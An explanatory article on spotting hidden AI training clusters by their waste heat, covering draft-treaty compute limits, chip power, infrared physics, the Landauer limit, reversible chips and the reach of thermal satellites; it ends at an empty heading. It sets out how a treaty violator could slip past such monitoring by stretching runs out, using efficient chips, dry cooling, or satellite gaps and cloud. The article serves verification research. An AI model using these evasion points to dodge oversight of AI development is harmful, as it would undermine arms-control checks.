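# Detecting hidden large-scale computing by its waste heat, from Earth orbit to other stars

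## What is being looked for, and why would its heat show?

Waste heat is the energy a machine gives off as heat after using it. A computer turns nearly all the electrical power it draws into waste heat, and a building or spacecraft full of computers has to shed this heat continuously or its chips will fail. Warm surfaces emit infrared light. Satellites already measure this light coming from the ground, and telescopes measure it coming from asteroids and from dust around other stars. In principle, the same instruments could detect a large computing installation whose owner has tried to hide it.

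The reason to look for hidden computing is arms control. States, or later settlements elsewhere in the solar system, might agree to limit the computing used for artificial intelligence, and one of them might secretly exceed the limit. Covert compute is hardware run secretly in breach of such a limit. Negotiators would target hardware because data and algorithms are so hard to count. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* points out that these copy easily, while advanced AI needs large clusters of physical chips, and one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking what known data centers do from making sure that nobody has hidden ones. Heat matters mostly for the second task.

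### How large is "large-scale"?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty of fifteen articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that superhuman AI built with present methods would probably end in catastrophe. The treaty would limit AI training by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used, each a single addition or multiplication. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP, and would put runs above 10²² FLOP under international monitoring. The authors call these figures best guesses. The limits are strict, since about 30 models had already passed 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the proposed ban, by 2025, according to MIRI's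 *Summary* (2026).

Outside observers can't see a FLOP total, so the draft also regulates hardware. It measures capacity in H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip that performs 990 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. Any cluster with more than the capacity of 16 H100s would have to move into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares such a cluster to what a well-funded university lab owns. Chips in different buildings count as one cluster if they are networked to work on the same job, even though their heat would appear in several places.

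An H100 chip draws 700 watts, but the other processors, memory and networking gear in its server also use power, as do the building's cooling and power conversion. To account for these, *Methodology*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks data centers, multiplies chip power by about 1.74 for the surrounding computing equipment, a factor taken from a newer Nvidia server, and then by 1.2 to 1.4 for the whole facility. The result for the H100 is roughly 1.5 to 1.7 kilowatts per chip. The table lists this power alongside training times calculated by Scher and colleagues, who assume 8-bit arithmetic (twice as fast as 16-bit) and chips doing useful work at half their top speed.

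| H100s or equivalent | Time to 10²² FLOP (monitored) | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP (banned) | Power of the whole facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | 23–27 kW |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | 150–170 kW |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 1.5–1.7 MW |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | 15–17 MW |
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | 150–170 MW |

All five rows describe the same offence. For a given chip, a limit on FLOP is in effect a limit on energy. At H100 efficiency, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP consumes between 410 and 480 megawatt-hours, about what forty American homes use in a year. A violator can release that energy as heat at 160 megawatts for an afternoon or at 25 kilowatts for two years. A thermal camera responds to power, so spreading the run over more time makes it harder to detect. The 16-chip rule exists to make this way of hiding a run impractically slow.

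Other definitions of "large-scale" would give the searcher an easier target. Baker and colleagues use the phrase for thousands of AI chips running for several months. Even one thousand H100s running for three months would perform nearly 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and draw about 1.5 megawatts. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March 2026, sets a threshold in watts. It would freeze construction of AI data centers, defined to include any site above 20 megawatts that uses liquid cooling or can supply at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack. It would also require the Secretary of Energy to report each site's thermal output. Twenty megawatts is enough for some 12,000 to 14,000 H100s, around 800 times the cluster size at issue in the draft treaty. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Sanders later proposed with Representative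 Greg Casar, would ban superintelligence outright, but it defines the banned system by its capabilities, which do not imply any particular wattage.

The largest sites in the range are the campuses that AI companies now run openly. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest in November 2026 was the New Carlisle site that Amazon operates for Anthropic, whose computing equipment can draw about 1,037 megawatts. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 followed at 946 megawatts and OpenAI's Abilene site at 824. The city of San Diego averages about 800. The site figures are estimates of capacity, usually accurate to within a factor of 1.4, and a site may draw less than its capacity. With cooling included, New Carlisle could give off about 1.2 gigawatts of heat, roughly fifty thousand times as much as the smallest cluster that the draft treaty regulates. Epoch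 AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

The lower end may move in the opposite direction. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which better algorithms cut the FLOP needed for a given capability to a third each year. Their draft restricts research partly for this reason. If the restriction failed, the smallest cluster of concern would also shrink to a third of its size each year, and after five years it would give off less than a two-hundredth of the heat.

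### Why the electricity comes out as heat

Nearly all the electrical energy that enters a data center leaves as heat, because energy is conserved and very little of it is stored or sent out in another form. Each time a transistor switches, a tiny charge flows through a resistance and warms the silicon. A finished calculation is stored as a pattern of charges or magnetised spots, which holds a negligible amount of energy. Fans set air moving, but friction soon turns that motion into heat as well. The light pulses that carry results out along optical fibres account for a trivial share of the megawatts coming in. In an aluminium smelter, by contrast, a good part of the electrical energy leaves the plant as chemical energy in the metal.

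Data center builders design on this basis, so Epoch AI can estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment, which is often visible in satellite pictures. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, its analysts counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure implied by a permit document. Where they had another estimate to compare with, the cooling method gave between 77% and 118% of it. The method estimates how much heat the builders expected to remove, but the heat on a particular day depends on how heavily the computers are being used.

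A facility's heat output doesn't show how much computing it does, because chips differ in efficiency. Epoch AI projected that the Abilene site would have the computing capacity of about a million H100s by November 2026. At 824 megawatts, that is about 0.8 kilowatts for each H100's worth of computing, whereas real H100s would need about 1.2 kilowatts before cooling. A violator with newer chips could therefore do about 50% more computing for the same heat. Erasing a bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, known as the Landauer limit, but today's hardware operates far above it.

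Heat does not show whether a computer is running a forbidden training run, forecasting the weather, or serving an old chatbot to the public. The UN Scientific Advisory Board makes a similar point about power meters that inspectors might attach to chips, which could record energy use over time but could not verify what was being computed. A thermal image from orbit is much cruder than a meter on the chip. It can support the inference that something in a certain place is using a certain amount of power, but identifying what that thing is and what it is doing requires other evidence.

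### From watts to an infrared signal

Four relations connect a machine's power to what a distant instrument records. All of them are textbook physics.

The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the power that a warm surface radiates. For a blackbody, an ideal emitter whose radiation depends only on its temperature and area,

P = σAT⁴

where P is the radiated power in watts, A the area in square metres and T the temperature in kelvin, counted from absolute zero (300 K is 27 °C). The constant σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. At 300 K every square metre emits 459 watts.

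A 100-megawatt installation in space has no air or river to carry heat away, so all its heat must leave through a radiator, a surface that sheds heat as infrared light. A blackbody at 300 K emits 459 watts per square metre, so a radiator emitting from one side would need about 218,000 square metres, equal to a square some 470 metres across. A panel emitting from both faces needs half that area, while a real material needs rather more because it radiates less well than a blackbody. Emission rises with the fourth power of temperature, so at 600 K the radiator could be sixteen times smaller.

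On the ground, however, air and water carry away much of a data center's heat, and the surroundings are also warm. Soil at 290 K radiates 401 watts per square metre. A roof at 300 K radiates only 58 watts per square metre more, and the observer has to detect that difference.

Wien's law gives the color of the glow. The wavelength at which a blackbody shines brightest is

λ = b/T

where b is 2,898 micrometre-kelvins. For a machine at 300 K the peak lies at 9.7 micrometres, in the mid-infrared, the band from roughly 5 to 30 micrometres. The Sun's surface, at about 5,800 K, peaks near 0.5 micrometres, in visible light. A cold, dark-painted machine far from the Sun may reflect almost no visible light and still shine in the mid-infrared, because that light is its own.

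Distance enters through the inverse-square law. Light from a source spreads over an ever larger sphere, so the flux F, the power arriving on each square metre of a detector, is

F = L/(4πd²)

Here L is the total power the source radiates and d is its distance. Doubling the distance cuts the flux to a quarter. The formula assumes that the source radiates equally in all directions. A flat, one-sided radiator appears four times as bright as the formula predicts when it directly faces the observer, and is nearly invisible when seen edge-on.

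Astronomers rarely quote the total flux, because an instrument records only part of the spectrum. They use the jansky, a unit of received brightness per unit of frequency, equal to 10⁻²⁶ watts per square metre per hertz. Faint infrared sources are measured in microjanskys, or millionths of a jansky. A 300 K blackbody that delivers a total of 10⁻¹⁹ watts per square metre has a peak brightness of about 0.35 microjanskys, near 17 micrometres. This differs from the 9.7 micrometres given by Wien's law because that figure is the peak of brightness per unit of wavelength.

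### Three distances

The same 100-megawatt radiator presents a different problem at each of three ranges. At a satellite in low orbit, 500 kilometres up, its flux is about 3 × 10⁻⁵ watts per square metre, or roughly a hundred million janskys. That is bright enough to detect, but it is hard to separate one warm patch from the warm planet around it and to identify what the patch is.

Distances within the solar system are usually measured in astronomical units (AU). One AU is the mean distance from Earth to the Sun, about 150 million kilometres. Pluto orbits at an average of about 40 AU. A radiator at that distance is 12 million times farther from the observer than one beneath a satellite, and appears more than a hundred trillion times fainter. Its flux at the observer is 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ watts per square metre, and its peak brightness is a little under one microjansky. The cold space behind it makes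 it easier to detect, but the observer has to search the whole sky.

The nearest stars are about 4 light-years away. A light-year, the distance light travels in a year, is about 63,000 AU. At 4 light-years, the 100-megawatt machine would be 6,300 times farther away than at Pluto's distance of 40 AU, and 40 million times fainter, at about 2 × 10⁻⁸ microjansky. An installation at 4 light-years would have to radiate 4 × 10¹⁵ watts, around two hundred times all the power humanity uses, to look as bright as the machine does at 40 AU. Interstellar searches have therefore looked for far bigger things, following the physicist Freeman Dyson, who argued in 1960 that a civilisation capturing most of its star's light would have to re-emit that energy as infrared.

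## How little heat could a computer give off?

The heat estimates so far assume H100 chips, but later chips could do the same computing with much less heat. The Landauer limit is the least heat an ordinary computer can give off when it erases information. Conventional chips will probably stop getting more efficient well before they reach this limit, but reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle go below it.

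### What it costs to erase a bit

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the limit in 1961. The argument needs only the second law of thermodynamics and the definition of entropy, which measures how many microscopic arrangements a system might be in. For W equally likely arrangements the entropy is

S = k ln W

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin.

Picture a memory that holds one bit as a particle in one of two neighbouring wells, with the left well standing for 0 and the right for 1. If either value is equally likely, W is 2 and the entropy is k ln 2. Erasing the bit means forcing the particle into the left well wherever it started. Only one arrangement remains, so the memory's entropy drops to zero. The second law forbids the total from falling, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy Q/T when they absorb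 heat Q, and therefore

Q ≥ kT ln 2

At 300 K this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Nothing in the argument depends on what the memory is made of.

A processor erases information constantly, even when nobody deletes a file. An AND gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, and 0 for the other three combinations, so the inputs can't be recovered from an output of 0. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) gives the example of addition. Once a computer has replaced 2 and 2 with 4, the original numbers can't be recovered from the result, because 1 and 3 also add up to 4.

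Erasing a known bit takes as much work as erasing a random one. Some philosophers have objected that the bits in a running program are determined by the input, so their entropy is already zero and erasing them should take no work. Charles Bennett, a colleague of Landauer's at IBM, answers this in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (2011). A device that can merge two states has to remove the barrier between them at some point. The particle storing the bit then spreads into twice the space, as a gas leaks into an empty chamber, and pushing it back takes kT ln 2 of work. For known bits this work is avoidable, because a programmer could have arranged the computation so that the merging never happened.

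For fifty years nobody tested the limit directly, because the heat is too small to measure with any thermometer. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, describe the first test, which they and colleagues published in 2012. They held a silica bead with a radius of one micrometre in water, using a laser that jumped between two spots 10,000 times a second to create two wells, one for each value of the bit. To erase the bit, they dimmed the laser to lower the barrier between the wells, moved the water cell so that the flow pushed the bead to one side, and raised the barrier again. They tracked the bead with a camera and calculated the heat from its path and the known drag of the water, repeating this a few hundred times for each setting. The average heat fell as the push became slower, and was roughly a constant plus a term inversely proportional to the duration.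 The constant was 0.72 kT, against a predicted 0.693 kT.

Their bead sometimes ended in the wrong well, and they averaged only over the successful runs. Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, avoided this problem by steering a smaller particle with electric forces that a computer updated every 10 milliseconds. This let them use a higher barrier, and every erasure succeeded. Very slow erasure used 0.71 ± 0.03 kT of energy. In a control experiment, they lowered and raised the barrier without pushing the particle to either side, so they erased nothing and used only 0.05 ± 0.03 kT. The control is the stronger evidence because it links the heat to the loss of information rather than to the handling of the particle. The limit applies to the average, and in both experiments random thermal motion sometimes helped a single erasure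 use less energy than the limit.

### How far above the limit are today's chips?

According to NVIDIA, a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 of its Rubin chips, the successors to Blackwell, can perform 7 × 10²⁰ 8-bit floating-point operations a second, or 7 × 10¹² per joule. Each operation therefore releases about 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules of heat, including the site's overheads. The heat per operation is half as large in 4-bit arithmetic and more than four times as large in 16-bit. The 8-bit figure is 50 million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit at 300 K.

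Part of that gap exists because one FLOP involves many erasures. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) describe a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit whole numbers using 16 AND gates and 12 adders, or about 300 transistors. About a tenth of the transistors in a working chip switch at each step, so they estimate a minimum of 30 switches per 4-bit FLOP. Control circuits and other overheads could raise that to 3,000. The size of a multiplication circuit grows with the square of the number of digits, so an 8-bit FLOP needs about four times as many switches. If each switch erases one bit, 1,000 erasures per 8-bit FLOP is a reasonable round figure. The Landauer limit for the operation is then 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules, and a Rubin site releases 50,000 times as much.

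Most of the remaining gap comes from reliability and wiring. A transistor with an energy barrier of only about kT would keep flipping at random, and Ho and colleagues estimate that reliable storage takes ten to a hundred times more energy. Moving data takes even more energy than processing it. In their survey of chips from the early 2020s, a 16-bit operation took about 150 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules), sending one bit across the chip took about 600, and fetching one bit from main memory took about 5,000.

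To estimate how good conventional chips could become, they add the energy of switching transistors to that of charging wires:

E = Q·N + c·L·N·V²

Q is the heat from one transistor switch and N is the number of switches per FLOP, with one wire charged for each switch. The wire has length L and capacitance c per unit length, and V is the supply voltage. The paper gives each quantity a range, such as 0.1 to 0.6 volts for V, and draws thousands of random combinations. The central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit FLOP per joule, with a standard deviation of about a factor of five in either direction. This is equivalent to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit FLOP per joule, around 200 times the efficiency of an H100. The estimate excludes reversible chips, optical connections and designs that compute inside the memory, so it applies only to the limit of present technology.

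Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) puts the historical doubling time at two years. At that pace, chips would achieve the full 200-fold improvement in about 16 years, or by the end of the 2030s counting from 2023.

For a whole facility, NVIDIA's Rubin does 5 to 6 times as many 8-bit operations per joule as the H100, but only about 2.5 times as many 16-bit operations. Improvement of 40% a year would give a factor of 3.8 over four years. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, explains that NVIDIA doubled the width of Rubin's arithmetic units for 4-bit and 8-bit numbers but left the 16-bit width unchanged. Much of the recent gain therefore comes from using shorter numbers. Designers can't shorten them many more times, because NVIDIA already quotes training speeds for 4-bit arithmetic and there is little room below that.

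### Can a computer avoid erasing?

Landauer considered a machine that would never delete anything, but rejected it because the record of old results would soon fill its memory. In 1973 Bennett solved this problem. His computer first runs the program forward and keeps every intermediate result. It then copies the answer into blank memory and runs the program backward, undoing each step until the intermediate results are gone. Only the original input and the answer remain, and the machine has erased nothing. Bennett argues that any deterministic computation can work this way if it can keep a copy of its input. The simplest version takes twice as long. In 1989 he showed that somewhat more memory could reduce the delay.

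A reversible program saves little on an ordinary chip, whose circuits waste energy whether or not they erase anything. A transistor circuit stores a 1 as charge on a small capacitance C. An ordinary chip connects it abruptly to a supply at voltage V and later drains it to ground, and over the full cycle it turns CV² of energy into heat. If the supply voltage instead rises gradually over a time t, less current flows through the circuit's resistance R, and the heat from charging is only about

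(RC/t)·CV²

provided t is much longer than RC. Engineers call this adiabatic switching. The supply can recover the stored energy by lowering its voltage just as gradually.

Running a reversible chip at half speed halves the heat per operation. The chip also does half as many operations a second, so its power falls to a quarter. Hannah Earley, a co-founder of Vaire Computing, a London company developing reversible chips, told FirstPrinciples that twice as many chips at half speed would do the same work for half the power. AI computing suits this arrangement because many chips can work on it in parallel.

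To give off less heat, a violator would need more chips, which negotiators hope to count. If a reversible chip running at full speed gave off as much heat as a Rubin chip, cutting a 100-megawatt site's heat to 1 megawatt would take a hundred times as many chips, or 4 million instead of 40,000.

Transistors leak some current even when idle, so a chip that runs more slowly loses more energy to leakage in each operation. The loss depends greatly on the type of transistor. Ho and colleagues calculate that 80 billion transistors of an older type would leak 520 watts, while the same number of a newer type would leak about a hundredth of a watt. Adiabatic circuits also lose energy when they erase information. According to *RENESIS* (2026), which presents software for designing reversible circuits, a gate that erases information loses the full CV², not just kT ln 2. Almost the whole design therefore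 has to be reversible, which requires extra wires and extra steps to undo intermediate results.

Errors also raise the minimum heat a computer must give off. When noise flips a bit at random, the computer's state becomes less certain, so its entropy rises. Correcting the error is a form of erasure because it brings several possible wrong states back to one right state. If noise flips one bit in a million operations, it adds about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ k of entropy per operation, and removing that entropy gives off at least a fifty-thousandth of the minimum heat from erasing one bit. That amount is tiny, but a real correction circuit would need many extra gates to find the error. Bennett wrote in 2011 that the thermodynamics of error correction was still in its infancy.

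A reversible computer also needs an extremely efficient power supply. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) explains that about as much power flows into a reversible chip as into an ordinary one, and the saving depends on how much flows back. To reduce the heat a hundredfold, the system must recover 99% of the energy.

JASON, a group of scientists that advises the U.S. government, recommended using reversible logic in 1984, and about a dozen programs have since made adiabatic test chips. In August 2025 Vaire tested a chip called Ice River, which combines reversible logic with an energy-recycling power supply on the same piece of silicon. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that it used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. In *Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50% of energy*, Earley told eeNews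 Europe that the logic was deliberately simple, mostly adders and shift registers (circuits that pass bits along a row). A 30% saving equals about one year of ordinary progress at Epoch AI's rate.

Superconducting circuits have come much closer to the limit. *Demonstration of Superconductor Shift Registers with Energy Dissipation Below Landauer's Thermodynamic Limit* (Tolpygo, Golden and Semenov, 2025) reports tests of a ring of 256 superconducting junctions, cooled to 4.2 K, in which bits travelled as tiny magnetic vortices. Moving a bit past one junction released less than kT ln 2 of heat as long as the bits went around the ring no more than about 1.4 billion times a second. This doesn't violate Landauer's limit, because the ring moves information without erasing it. The ring also doesn't compute anything. A second ring, which included components proposed for reversible logic, released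 about 16 times kT ln 2 per step.

Loss (2026), in *Classical Reversible Computation by Quantum Coherence*, notes that adiabatic versions of ordinary silicon circuits still move thousands of kT per logic node. He proposes using electron spins instead, and calculates a loss of about 100 times kT ln 2 per gate at 4 K, based on the properties of an existing device. Better devices might bring the loss below the Landauer limit. The proposal covers the gates and their energy loss, and is still far from a working AI cluster. Searchers in 2026 therefore have little reason to worry about reversible hardware, but the Landauer limit may not always set a minimum for the heat a computer gives off.

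### Would a colder computer help?

The Landauer limit is proportional to temperature, so a computer at 100 K could erase three times as many bits per joule as one at 300 K. The limit falls with temperature because a joule of heat carries away more entropy when it leaves at a lower temperature, as Wright (2023) explains in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*.

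Erasing a bit releases less heat at low temperatures, but on Earth the refrigerator needed to keep a computer cold cancels this advantage. Even an ideal refrigerator that removes heat Q at a temperature T₁ must release Q·T₂/T₁ into a room at T₂. Erasing a bit at T₁ produces at least kT₁ ln 2, so the room receives at least kT₂ ln 2, the same limit as for a computer at room temperature, and real refrigerators release more. Superconducting circuits can still save energy overall if they are efficient enough, but they can't reduce the heat that erasure adds to the room below the room-temperature limit.

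A machine in space can radiate straight to a cold sky, but a blackbody at 100 K emits only 5.7 watts per square metre, 81 times less than at 300 K. For a fixed number of erasures per second at the Landauer limit, the colder machine produces a third of the heat but needs 27 times the radiator area. The area scales as 1/T³, so at 30 K it would be a thousand times larger than at 300 K. If the machine used the same 100 megawatts at 100 K, it would need a one-sided radiator of almost 18 square kilometres, compared with 0.22 at 300 K. Very cold radiators would also glow at longer wavelengths, which would affect a search in other ways.

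Today's chips would gain much less than threefold from the same cooling. Cooling reduces their leakage and wire resistance, but most of their heat comes from charging wires and transistors at voltages far above the thermal minimum.

### One training run at three levels of efficiency

A training run of 10²⁸ FLOP, ten thousand times the size that the draft treaty would ban, is within reach of open industry. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the Colossus 2 site has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. At half its top speed in 8-bit arithmetic, it would finish the run in about eleven weeks.

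Suppose a covert project spreads the run evenly over a year. The table gives its average power for a Rubin site working at half its top speed, for conventional chips at the efficiency ceiling estimated by Ho and colleagues, and for the Landauer limit at 300 K with 1,000 erasures per FLOP. Converting the ceiling to 8-bit arithmetic makes it a quarter of the 4-bit figure. The last two rows leave out cooling, power conversion and idle hardware, so a real site would give off more heat. The radiator is a one-sided blackbody at 300 K, like one a machine in space might use.

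| Efficiency | Useful FLOP per joule | Energy for the run | Average power over a year | Radiator area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin site, 2026 | 3.5 × 10¹² | 790 GWh | 90 MW | 200,000 m² |
| Ceiling for conventional chips | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 2.4 GWh | 270 kW | 590 m² |
| Landauer limit | 3.5 × 10¹⁷ | 8 MWh | 0.9 kW | 2 m² |

At the conventional ceiling, the run gives off as much heat as a facility with about 170 H100s does today. At the Landauer limit, it gives off less than an electric kettle. The factor-of-five uncertainty in the ceiling means the first figure could be anywhere from about 50 kilowatts to 1.4 megawatts, and the range of switches that Ho and colleagues consider puts the second between about 0.1 and 11 kilowatts. Reversible computing could give off even less heat, because it removes most of the erasures on which the figure in the last row depends.

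The smallest run the treaty would ban, 10²⁴ FLOP, needs a ten-thousandth of these amounts. Spread over a year, it would average 9 kilowatts on Rubin chips and about 27 watts at the conventional ceiling. No camera in orbit, however good, could pick out so little heat.

All these figures assume a fixed task, but the AI industry has kept increasing the amount of computing it does. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that as of 2025 the power needed to train frontier models was doubling every year, despite steady gains in efficiency. Since mid-2024, the record power capacity of a single data center has doubled every ten months, while computing capacity has doubled every seven. These rates imply that computing per watt has improved by roughly 40% a year, the usual rate for chips. Builders have used the whole efficiency gain for more computing and have added power as well.

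A project that behaves this way emits as much heat as its power supply allows. With 100 megawatts of power, it emits 100 megawatts of heat whether it uses Rubins or chips at the conventional ceiling, though the chips at the ceiling do over 300 times as much useful computing. A violator racing against rivals with equally good chips has a reason to use all the power available, but one who needs only a single forbidden model, of a size known in advance, can wait for better chips and emit less heat.

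The same difference affects whether a limit on computing should be set in FLOP or in watts. A limit in FLOP allows the same amount of computing as chips improve, but breaking it produces less heat every year. Violations of a limit in watts, like the 20-megawatt threshold in Sanders's moratorium bill, would remain equally easy to see from a distance, but the computing possible within that limit would grow more than 300-fold by the time chips reached the conventional ceiling on efficiency.

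## What can satellites see of data centers on Earth, and what escapes them?

A thermal camera in orbit has to distinguish a data center from ground that is almost as warm, through the atmosphere. Water vapour and carbon dioxide absorb most infrared light, but two bands get through fairly well, the mid-wave (about 3 to 5 micrometres) and the long-wave (about 8 to 14 micrometres). Emission from anything near room temperature peaks in the long-wave band. A blackbody at 300 K emits 38% of its power in that band and about 1% in the mid-wave band.

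The mid-wave band is still useful because shorter wavelengths give sharper pictures. The smallest detail a telescope can separate is proportional to the wavelength divided by the width of its mirror. From 500 kilometres up, separating two points 3.5 metres apart takes a mirror about 0.7 metres wide at 4 micrometres, but 1.7 metres wide at 10. Mid-wave brightness also changes more with temperature. Warming a surface from 300 to 301 K brightens it by about 4% at 4 micrometres and by 1.6% at 10. But sunlight contains some mid-wave light, so daytime pictures mix reflected sunlight with heat, which makes them harder to interpret than night pictures.

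### How a camera turns brightness into temperature

The camera measures how much infrared light arrives from the patch of ground that each pixel covers, and software calculates the temperature at which a blackbody would look equally bright. This temperature needs correcting for the effects of the air and the surface. The air absorbs some of the ground's light and adds some of its own, in amounts that depend on humidity. Real surfaces also emit less than a blackbody at the same temperature, and the ratio, called emissivity, varies with the material. At 10 micrometres, a roof that emits 5% less than a blackbody looks about 3 K colder than it is. Bare metal can look tens of degrees colder, because it mostly reflects the cold sky.

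Zhang (2000), in *Uses of Commercial Satellite Imagery in FMCT Verification*, studied how satellites might check compliance with a proposed treaty against producing plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. He points out that an inspector rarely needs a building's true temperature. The temperature difference between the building and its surroundings matters more, and cameras measure it better.

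That difference converts easily into watts. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, a blackbody at temperature T that warms by a small amount ΔT emits, on each square metre, an extra

ΔF ≈ 4σT³ΔT

At 300 K this is 6.1 watts per square metre for each kelvin. Multiplying it by the pixel area and the smallest temperature difference the camera can register gives the smallest increase in radiated heat that the camera could detect in one pixel. The table lists this minimum for three instruments that Zhang describes and for HotSat-2, a commercial satellite that the British company SatVu launched in March 2026. HotSat-2's pixel size comes from the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, and the satellite's sensitivity of 1 K is an assumption.

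| Instrument | Pixel width | Smallest temperature difference | Extra radiated heat needed in one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landsat-5 (1984) | 120 m | 0.5–1 K | 44–88 kW |
| Landsat-7 (1999) | 60 m | 0.5–1 K | 11–22 kW |
| ASTER (1999) | 90 m | 0.2 K | 10 kW |
| HotSat-2 (2026) | 3.5 m | 1 K (assumed) | 0.075 kW |

Landsat is a series of U.S. government satellites whose images are free, and ASTER is a joint American and Japanese instrument. Newer public instruments have thermal pixels of similar size, about 100 metres for Landsat 8 and 9 and about 70 metres for ECOSTRESS, which NASA mounted on the International Space Station in 2018. Military satellites may see much finer detail. Zhang notes that American KH-12 spy satellites reportedly resolve 10 centimetres in visible light, and that the same optics could produce thermal images with 2-metre resolution.

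Neighbouring patches of ground differ in temperature by several kelvin for reasons unrelated to computers. In practice, this variation limits what HotSat-2 can detect, although in theory the satellite could register less heat than a resting person gives off.

Searching a whole country is also slower with fine pixels. One square kilometre fills 100 Landsat 8 pixels but about 82,000 HotSat pixels, so a camera like HotSat's is better for checking a list of suspected sites than for surveying a country. Landsat 8 and 9 each pass over a given place every 16 days. ECOSTRESS passes every few days at different times of day, which helps an analyst compare day with night.

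Cloud lengthens the gaps between observations because it blocks both thermal bands, so the camera records the cold cloud top instead. An infrared camera therefore can't monitor a cloudy region "regardless of weather", although SatVu's marketing page *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* advertises this.

Gaps of a week or two between satellite passes hardly matter for detecting a plutonium reactor, which by Zhang's figures has to irradiate its fuel for more than a month. But a cluster of 100,000 H100s could start and finish a banned training run within such a gap. The building and its cooling equipment would still be there on the next pass.

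### Where the heat of a 100-megawatt site goes

Khazna, a data center company in the United Arab Emirates, announced a 100-megawatt site in Ajman covering 100,000 square metres. At full load it would give off 1,000 watts per square metre, about as much as the midday sun delivers. If the roof had to radiate all of this heat on top of its normal emission, it would settle at about 400 K (127 °C), and any thermal satellite would detect it immediately.

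In a real data center, operators keep the halls cool to protect the chips, and pumps and fans move the heat to cooling equipment outside. If 1% of the heat, or 10 watts per square metre, leaked through the roof, the roof would warm by about 0.6 K in a light wind. For each kelvin of warming, the air would carry off roughly 10 watts per square metre and radiation another 6.

Sunlight easily hides a difference of that size. If one roof absorbs 60% of the sunshine and its neighbour absorbs 50%, strong sun of 800 watts per square metre makes the first about 5 K warmer by the same arithmetic. Even at night, Zhang warns, roofs and open ground cool at different rates depending on their material and exposure to wind, so a reliable detection needs more warming than the minimum the camera can detect.

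The cooling equipment is a better target, but little of the heat passing through it becomes infrared light. In a wet cooling tower, warm water trickles through a stream of air and partly evaporates. By Zhang's figures, if the air enters at 20 °C and leaves 10 degrees warmer, each kilogram of dry air takes up 10 kilojoules by warming and another 28 by carrying off 12 grams of evaporated water. Nearly three-quarters of the heat therefore leaves in the vapour. A 100-megawatt site cooled this way would evaporate about 2,700 tonnes of water a day.

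Warm air and vapour are almost invisible to the camera because it works in bands where air is transparent, and a gas that absorbs little light at a given wavelength also emits little. If the vapour condenses into a white plume, the droplets emit across the whole band, and a satellite can record them. A site with dry coolers blows out only warm air, about 10 tonnes every second for 100 megawatts at the same 10-degree rise, so any detectable signal must come from the warm metal coils and fan housings.

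The heat signal can be small, as at the Google building in Omaha whose cooling towers Epoch AI counted. Its fourteen fans have a combined opening of about 330 square metres and can remove 210 megawatts of heat. If the plume leaving them looks 10 K warmer than its surroundings, it radiates an extra 20 kilowatts, or one ten-thousandth of the heat going through the towers. Even if all fourteen fans fell inside a single pixel, that would be too little for Landsat-5 to detect, borderline for Landsat-7 and about twice the detection threshold for ASTER. On a HotSat image, each fan would cover about two pixels. The plume would be easier to detect if it spread out before evaporating, and Zhang assumes in one case that it grows to four times the area of the tower tops.

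Waste heat is also hard to detect in the surrounding land because it thins out quickly. If 100 megawatts spread evenly over a circle 5 kilometres in radius, it would add 1.3 watts per square metre and warm the surface by less than a tenth of a kelvin. Replacing fields with roofs and asphalt warms the ground by several kelvin in sunshine, even if the computers are off, so a before-and-after comparison around a new site mostly measures the effect of construction.

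### What Landsat recorded at nuclear plants

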